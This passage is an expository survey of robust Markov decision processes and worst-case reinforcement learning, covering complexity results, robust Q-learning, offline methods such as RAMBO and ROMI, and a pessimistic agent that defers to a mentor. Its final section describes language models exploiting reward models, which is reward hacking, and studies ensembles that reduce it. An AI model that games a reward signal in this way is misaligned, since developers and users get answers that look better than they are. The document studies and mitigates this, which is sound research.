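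No such programme exists for s-rectangular sets in general. Zhong and Ye give an example with three states and $\gamma = \tfrac12$ in which the value $x$ of one state satisfies $x = 2/(4-x)$, so $x = 2 - \sqrt2$. The only optimal stationary policy chooses one action there with probability $\sqrt2 - 1$. A linear programme with rational inputs and a finite optimum always has a rational optimal solution, so it cannot represent these irrational numbers exactly. For s-rectangular sets, Suilen and Pérez prove only that a computer can decide whether some policy reaches a given value with a polynomial amount of memory, though this may take a very long time.

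Suilen and Pérez also apply robust planning to bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states of an MDP behave. They turn the metric into a robust MDP whose states are pairs of the original states. The planner picks the action that reveals the greatest difference, and nature pairs up the next states to make that difference as small as possible.

If two machines with $q = 0.1$ and $q = 0.3$ both run, nature keeps both working with probability 0.7, breaks both with probability 0.1 and breaks only the second with probability 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the usual weights of $1-\gamma$ on reward differences and $\gamma$ on next states, the distance between the two working machines is 4.7. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives 47, an upper limit on the difference between their optimal values. The actual difference is 25.2. The standard way to compute the metric resembles value iteration,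 but robust policy iteration was more efficient in Suilen and Pérez's experiments.

### When the discount factor is part of the input

All these polynomial bounds treat $\gamma$ as fixed. If $\gamma$ is part of the input, a few digits can make the bounds enormous. At $\gamma = 0.999999$, $T$ is about 14.5 million, and each additional 9 in $\gamma$ multiplies it by more than ten. Linear programming solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time for any $\gamma$, but nobody knows whether robust MDPs have a comparable method.

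Suilen and Pérez show that finding such an algorithm would settle the old question of whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time. In a parity game, two players move a token along the arrows of a graph forever. Every node has a number, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. The best known algorithms for these games take slightly more than polynomial time. One can translate a parity game into a game with discounted payoffs, and then into a robust MDP in which nature may choose any distribution over the possible successors.

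With these uncertainty sets, the worst-model criterion is the same as Heger's worst-outcome criterion. A polynomial-time algorithm for Heger's criterion with $\gamma$ as an input would therefore also solve parity games in polynomial time, even though the criterion's inner problem only requires finding the smallest number in a list.

The problem is probably not NP-hard, however, because it has short proofs for both yes and no answers, which NP-hard problems are not expected to have. If some policy guarantees a given value, that policy is a short proof, since evaluating it takes polynomial time. If no policy does, a single worst model is a short proof, because solving the ordinary MDP for that model shows that every policy falls short.

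Suilen and Pérez say it is unknown whether ordinary policy iteration takes polynomial time when $\gamma$ is part of the input, but Zhong and Ye cite a 2012 result by Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers that it can take exponentially many rounds.

### Average reward

Some planners care about the average reward per step over a very long time, with no discounting, and this can change the decision. A machine that always runs earns an average of $(10-20q)/(1+q)$ per step, against 5 for maintenance, so the break-even value of $q$ falls from 0.222 to 0.2. With $q$ between 0.192 and 0.208, as after 10,000 recorded runs, the discounting planner runs the machine, but a planner who maximises the worst-case average maintains it, because running earns only 4.83 per step at $q = 0.208$.

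As in reachability problems, the average reward can also jump when a probability rises even slightly above zero. Suppose a run never causes an ordinary breakdown but has a probability between 0 and 0.001 of destroying the machine, which then earns nothing ever again. When the machine runs constantly, the average reward is 10 if that probability is zero and 0 if it is positive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted value falls only from 100 to 99.1 as the probability rises from 0 to 0.001.

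The running-time arguments also fail under the average criterion, because without a discount factor below 1, a round of updates may not shrink the error. A planner can approximate this criterion by setting $\gamma$ close to 1, but the bounds grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In 2024, Chatterjee and colleagues showed how to solve average-reward robust MDPs with rectangular sets by turning them into stochastic games. The game gives nature one move for each corner of the uncertainty set, so it can again be exponentially large.

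## Learning agents that plan for the worst plausible model, 2002–2026

Robust dynamic programming starts from a known uncertainty set and stores a value for every state. The designer of a walking robot usually doesn't have such a set, and a table can't list every combination of joint angles and speeds. Researchers have therefore adapted worst-case planning to agents that learn from experience and approximate their value functions.

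### Training against an opponent

In *Minimax Differential Dynamic Programming* (2002), Morimoto and Atkeson designed a controller for a simulated two-legged robot about 0.4 metres tall. Their method starts from one walking trajectory and approximates the future cost near it with a quadratic function, so it needs no values for distant states. At each step, the controller chooses joint torques that minimise this cost. As in H∞ control, an imagined opponent chooses disturbing torques that maximise the cost minus a penalty for the size of the disturbance. The method works backwards along the trajectory to compute the best torques and a rule for correcting small deviations.

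They then added friction to the joints, which the controller's model did not include. With a little friction, every controller they tested kept the robot walking. With three times as much, a hand-tuned controller fell after 49 steps and a controller optimised without an opponent fell after 24. The minimax controller was still walking after 1,000 steps, when they stopped the trial. With no friction, its torque cost was 9% higher than that of the controller optimised without an opponent.

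Morimoto and Atkeson also let the robot learn the effect of the friction from its own walking data. They then redesigned the controller with the learned model, which cut the torque cost under heavy friction by a third. Caution helped the robot learn, because a robot that soon falls over collects little data. In the machine example, however, the max-min operator's caution prevents learning.

In Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2005), both the agent and its opponent learn from experience. One component learns to control the system, a second learns to disturb it, and a third estimates the resulting value. Pinto and colleagues applied the same idea to neural-network policies in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the opponent pushes on a simulated robot. Rigter describes the training as alternating between small changes to the agent's policy that raise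 the expected return and small changes to the opponent's policy that lower it. In later variants, the opponent adds noise to the agent's actions or occasionally takes control.

The designer of an opponent that applies forces sets its maximum strength, whereas in a robust MDP evidence determines which models nature may choose. Years of data on a joint's friction would shrink the set of plausible models but leave the opponent as strong as before. The opponent can also imitate only changes that a force can produce. A torque at the knee has much the same effect as extra friction there, but it poorly imitates a sensor that reports the wrong angle.

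An opponent that takes over the agent's actions is even more limited. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, assumed that an attacker controls the next action with probability $\varkappa$. Their version of Q-learning moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\left[(1-\varkappa)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \varkappa\min_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

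The agent can prepare for attacks it has never experienced if its designer supplies $\varkappa$. Klima and colleagues used Szepesvári and Littman's theory of generalised MDPs to prove convergence. For the machine, however, the attacker could only choose between running and maintaining, and could not raise the probability of a breakdown during a run. The method therefore does not directly protect the operator against a wrong estimate of $q$.

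Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, point out that adversarial training requires a simulator whose transitions the trainer can alter at will. They also note that nobody had proved that the method converges to the optimal robust policy.

### Robust Q-learning

Wang and Zou's own method learns from a single stream of ordinary transitions, for example from an imperfect simulator, and leaves the simulator unchanged. The process that generates the data is the nominal model $\hat P$, which the learner does not know. The uncertainty set for each state and action is

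$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \left\{(1-R)\,\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a) + R\,p \;:\; p \text{ is any distribution over states}\right\}.$$

The R-contamination set contains models in which, with probability $R$, nature may send the process to any state. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the set as suitable for systems that face random disturbances, attacks or outliers in the data.

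The inner problem is easy, because nature puts all of its share on the state with the lowest value. In terms of rewards, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma(1-R)\,V(s') + \gamma R\,\min_{x} V(x)\right],$$

where $V(x) = \max_{a'} Q(x,a')$ and the minimum covers all states. With $R = 0$ this is ordinary Q-learning.

The observed next state $s'$ replaces the unknown nominal distribution. This works because the worst-case value is linear in that distribution, so sampling errors average out. It would fail for a KL set of the kind Nilim and El Ghaoui used, which keeps unobserved events at probability zero. After a single observation, such a set would contain only the distribution that puts all probability on $s'$, and the method would reduce to ordinary Q-learning.

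The learner stores only the table of $Q$ values, which has 5,000 numbers for 500 states and ten actions, compared with 2.5 million for a full transition model. Wang and Zou proved that the estimates converge to the correct robust values under the usual conditions on the learning rate. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same set and update.

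The simplicity of the set has a less welcome consequence. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) notes that the penalty it adds does not depend on the policy. The Bellman equation shows why this matters:

$$v(s) = \max_a\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\right\} + \gamma R\,\min_x v(x).$$

The last term is the same for every state and action. Adding a constant to all rewards never changes which policy is best, so the best policy against contamination is the one an ordinary planner would choose under the nominal model with the lower discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$, which gives less weight to future rewards.

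In the machine example, this can make the operator less cautious. Suppose the nominal $q$ is 0.2 and $R = 0.125$, so that the worst breakdown probability during a run is 0.3. With the interval from 0.1 to 0.3, which has the same worst breakdown probability, the operator maintains the machine. But in the worst case under contamination, the machine also breaks during maintenance with probability 0.125, and a repair fails with the same probability. Always running is then worth 30.0 and always maintaining 21.9, so the operator runs the machine. The effective discount factor is 0.7875, so the cost of a repair, which comes one step later, weighs less, and the break-even value of $q$ rises from 0.222 to 0.254.

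One remedy is to let nature choose only among the states that can follow each action. Maintenance is then safe again, so the operator chooses it, but the learner has to know which transitions are possible, as in Heger's Bellman equation.

In Wang and Zou's experiments, robust Q-learning earned much higher rewards than ordinary Q-learning when both trained on a misspecified model. Ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-R)$ would eventually find the same policy as robust Q-learning, so this comparison alone does not show that the uncertainty set does more than shorten the planning horizon.

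### How many samples a robust policy needs

Wang and Zou also bounded the number of steps that is enough to bring every estimate within $\epsilon$ of its correct value. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}.$$

Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of time the learner spends on the least-visited state-action pair, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how long the starting state noticeably affects the process. Halving the permitted error quadruples the first term, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000. The bound for ordinary Q-learning that they used as a benchmark has the same form, so by this measure robustness increases the number of samples by at most a constant factor. Both bounds give a sufficient number of samples, but a learner may need far fewer.

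In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2023), Shi, Li and colleagues compared how many samples the best possible method needs to learn a robust policy and an ordinary one, assuming that the learner can sample any action in any state. The answer depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. If the set limits total variation, which is half the L1 distance, learning a robust policy takes no more samples than learning an ordinary one, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. If it limits $\sum(p-\hat p)^2/\hat p$, as in one of Iyengar's families, learning a robust policy can take far more.

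For total variation, the requirement grows as

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\max(1-\gamma,\sigma)\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the limit on the distance. For an ordinary MDP, $(1-\gamma)^3$ replaces the first two factors in the denominator. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the robust requirement is thus ten times smaller. As with contamination, nature can always send some probability to the worst state, which shortens the effective planning horizon and leaves less to learn. The saving comes from asking an easier question, so it does not mean that the learner finds the ordinary optimal policy any faster.

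### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must choose a policy before it acts, using only a fixed set of recorded transitions. The obvious approach, fitting a model to the records and finding the best policy in that model, tends to fail where records are scarce, because a planner that compares many actions favours those whose value the model happens to overestimate. Researchers call this model exploitation.

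Uehara and Sun proposed choosing the policy with the best expected return under the worst model that fits the data. In Rigter's account, the uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{P}_D = \left\{P \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)^2\right] \le \xi\right\},$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $\hat P$ is the model that makes the recorded transitions most likely, and TV is the total variation distance. The average covers only the states and actions in the dataset. An action that never appears there contributes nothing to it, so nature may give that action any outcome.

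Suppose the machine's records come from an operator who always maintained it. Nature can then set $q$ to 1, which makes constant running worth −42.1. The planner maintains, as a cautious person might. Now suppose instead that the records come from an operator who always ran the machine. They show $q = 0.3$ but contain no maintenance, so nature can assume that maintenance breaks the machine every time. With known rewards, constant maintenance would then be worth

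$$\frac{5 - 0.9\times 20}{1 - 0.81} = -68.4,$$

and the planner runs the machine for 36.2, although maintenance is really worth 50. The method therefore favours familiar actions, which are not always the safe ones.

Actions with few records fall between these extremes. If $\xi = 0.0001$, nature can raise $q$ by at most 0.014 when runs make up half of the data, and by at most 0.1 when they make up 1%. In both cases nature uses its whole allowance on runs and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The set is not rectangular because all states and actions share this allowance.

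Uehara and Sun proved that, with high probability, the chosen policy is nearly as good as any policy whose states and actions the dataset covers well. The bound on the shortfall grows with the square root of a coverage number, which is at most the highest ratio of how often the other policy visits a state-action pair to how often the dataset contains it. A ratio of 10 can raise the bound by a factor of about 3.2. If the other policy uses an action that the dataset lacks, the ratio is infinite and the bound may be too large to be useful. The theorem assumes that the true model belongs to the class from which the planner selects models.

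### RAMBO

Uehara and Sun gave no practical algorithm. Rigter's thesis includes one called RAMBO (Robust Adversarial Model-Based Offline reinforcement learning), which Rigter and colleagues published in 2022. It starts by fitting a group of neural networks to the data, each of which predicts the next state and the reward. It then alternates between two kinds of update:

- The policy update raises the expected return. It uses recorded transitions together with short simulated sequences of two or five steps, which start from recorded states.
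- The model update lowers the value of the current policy while continuing to fit the data. It minimises

$$\lambda V^\pi_P - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\log P(s',r\mid s,a)\right].$$

The second term penalises predictions that fit the records badly. The weight $\lambda$ on the first term is at most 0.0003, so the second term dominates wherever there are records. Where there are none, only the first term acts directly, and the model becomes steadily more pessimistic. RAMBO replaces the limit $\xi$ with a penalty of fixed weight.

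The algorithm lowers the value by changing the model itself, so it needs no separate opponent. It compares each simulated outcome with the average for the same state and action. In the machine example with $q = 0.2$ and future values of 50 and 25, a run is worth 55 if the machine survives, 32.5 if it breaks, and 50.5 on average. The update therefore makes survival less likely and a breakdown more likely.

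Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a collection of simulated-robot datasets that researchers use to compare offline methods. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Over twelve datasets from three walking or running robots, RAMBO averaged 68.9, compared with 64.4 for MOReL, the best of the earlier methods they compared. Without the adversarial updates, RAMBO's average fell to 57.9, although it did best without them ($\lambda = 0$) on some datasets.

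RAMBO did worse than most competing methods on datasets that included expert behaviour. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, it scored a total of 67, compared with 378 for the best method, which learned no model.

The headline score also depends on information an offline learner would not have. For each dataset, the researchers tested three settings in the true simulator and reported the best score. When they chose the settings from the training data alone, the average fell to 65.5.

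### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, asked why RAMBO needs such a small weight $\lambda$. On one of the running-robot datasets, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.005 made no clear difference to the estimated values. At 0.05 the estimates became extremely negative, and at 0.1 training collapsed. A worst case over realistic models would have a lower bound, just as the machine's return under constant running can't fall below −42.1. But nothing keeps a neural network's predictions realistic where it has no data.

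Their alternative, ROMI, trains the model to predict a state about as bad as the worst one within a radius $\xi$ of each recorded next state. The radius sets the degree of pessimism. Training stayed stable for radii from 0.01 to 10, and larger radii gave lower value estimates, as expected.

Qiao and colleagues derive the neighbourhoods from a Wasserstein set, which limits the average distance that nature moves probability. Their formula is exact if nature may move no probability farther than $\xi$. When only the average distance is limited, nature can lower the value further by moving a little probability a long way. Suppose all states within a distance of 1 of the predicted state are worth 50 and a state at a distance of 10 is worth 0. With $\xi = 1$, the neighbourhood's worst value is 50, but nature could move a tenth of the probability to the distant state and reduce the expected value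 to 45. ROMI therefore protects better against many small errors in the predicted state than against a rare large one.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) questioned whether offline agents need pessimism. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models on the same data and treats them as equally likely. It then trains a policy with memory to maximise the average return over these models, so the agent can learn during use which model fits best.

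Two slot machines illustrate the difference between avoiding an untested action and trying it. The first pays 1 with probability 0.5, and the dataset contains no plays of the second. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays the first and earns 50 on average in 100 plays. Suppose another agent tries the second machine ten times and then correctly picks the better one for the remaining 90 plays. It earns 47 on average if the second machine pays 1 with probability 0.2, and 80 if that probability is 0.8. A short trial loses little here because a bad result is only a missed payment, but it could be unacceptable if one play might destroy the machine.

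The table gives average scores on the twelve D4RL walking and running datasets. CQL learns no model and lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data, while MOBILE and VIPO learn models and penalise uncertain predictions.

| Method | Rigter | Qiao and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 64.0 | 59.1 | 61.6 |
| RAMBO | 68.9 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| MOBILE | – | 71.5 | 80.0 |
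| ROMI | – | 79.5 | – |
| NEUBAY | – | – | 80.1 |
| VIPO | – | – | 83.6 |

The columns are not fully comparable because Qiao and colleagues trained MOBILE for one million steps, while its developers trained it for three million. This may explain much of its lower score. RAMBO still scores clearly below the newer methods, both with and without pessimism. On nine datasets from NeoRL, a second collection with narrower data, ROMI totalled 472 and RAMBO 383. CQL reached 466, so a learned model helped little there.

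The results depend more on the kind of data than the average scores show. Ni and colleagues sorted 33 datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY raised its score on one narrow dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but heavy penalties made results significantly worse on 6 of the 8 low-quality datasets in that test. Pessimism thus helps most when the data record good behaviour and little else. Like Rigter and colleagues, Ni and colleagues chose some settings by testing policies in the true environment.

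These benchmarks test a policy in the environment that produced the data, so they measure protection against gaps in the data but not against later changes such as a worn joint or a heavier load. Gu and colleagues built *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) to test for such changes. It offers more than sixty tasks and can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself. Gu and colleagues found significant weaknesses in every standard and robust algorithm they tested. They also observed that researchers usually test a robust method against only one type of disturbance, in an environment of their own, so good published results may be poor evidence of how the method handles other changes.

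### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter applied the worst-model criterion to a different kind of safety problem in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Designers cannot list every disaster a capable agent might cause, so Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that avoids causing unprecedented events, even ones nobody has described in advance. Rigter counts their agent among the algorithms for robust MDPs, although the agent does not assume that the world is an MDP with a known set of states.

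The agent has a countable list of models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then plans for the worst model in this group. A higher $\beta$ admits more models and makes the agent more pessimistic. The agent can also let a mentor choose the next action, either a person or an existing policy that the designers trust.

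The main theorem is that designers can make the probability that the agent itself ever causes a given kind of unprecedented event as small as they like by setting $\beta$ high enough. A simplified argument uses an event that some action would certainly cause, and a "disaster model" that agrees with the true model until the event first occurs and then predicts the lowest possible reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant until it occurs.

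Bayes' rule rarely turns strongly against the truth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model's probability never falls below $\delta$ times its starting value. The same then holds for the disaster model. If its starting probability is $w$, it always keeps at least $\delta w$. The agent can leave a model out of its group only if that model's probability is at most $1-\beta$, so any

$$\beta > 1 - \delta w$$

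keeps the disaster model in the group. The agent then expects the worst from any action that would cause the event. It chooses something else or, if every option looks equally bad, asks the mentor.

Suppose the mentor has always maintained the machine. One disaster model predicts endless losses after the first run. As long as this model stays in the group, the agent will not run the machine, even if $q$ is really 0.001 and running is worth 99.7. If the mentor runs the machine once without disaster, that refutes the model, and a run is no longer unprecedented. Models that predict disaster on the second or third run remain, but they usually start with lower probabilities.

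The argument holds only if the agent's list includes both the true model and the disaster model. The agent must also be extremely pessimistic. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $w = 0.001$, the threshold $\beta$ must exceed 0.99999. A disaster model that takes longer to describe usually has a smaller $w$ and requires a still higher $\beta$. With $\beta$ this high, the group also contains models in which novelties that are actually harmless lead to disaster, so the agent avoids useful discoveries along with dangerous ones.

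A second theorem shows that, despite this caution, the agent's expected return in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. The agent is not guaranteed to do better than the mentor. It is also an idealisation, because planning over all the models on such a list would take far more computation than any real system has. RAMBO, by contrast, runs on ordinary hardware, but its neural networks provide no comparable assurance that the worst relevant model is in the set.

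### The lowest score of several reward models

The second safety proposal applies the worst case to rewards instead of transitions. Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons to predict how much they would like an answer. The score can keep rising long after the answers have stopped improving, because the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. This is another example of model exploitation, but here the error is in the reward.

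One defence is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores for each answer. Suppose three models score one answer 7, 7 and 2, and another 5, 5 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, but the second ranks higher because its lowest score is 5 rather than 2. The models' scores tend to differ more on unfamiliar answers, so those answers receive low scores, as actions outside a dataset do.

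Taking the lowest score for each answer is more pessimistic than applying the worst-model criterion to the same reward models. Suppose one reward model scores a language model's answers to two questions 8 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 8. Each reward model's average score is 5, so the worst-model value is 5. The lowest score for each answer is 2, so the average is 2. Taking the lowest score lets nature switch reward models between questions, just as a rectangular set lets it combine transition probabilities from different models.

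Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the rule in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. When they generated many answers and selected the highest-scoring one, pessimistic scoring almost eliminated the decline in quality and improved results by up to 70%. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, pessimistic scoring reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model prevented it.

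*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that using a group of reward models helps more when the models differ more. Groups whose members came from separate pretraining runs worked better than groups that differed only in the final stage of training. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all members of a group shared some errors. For example, if every reward model scores long answers too high, the lowest score is also too high.
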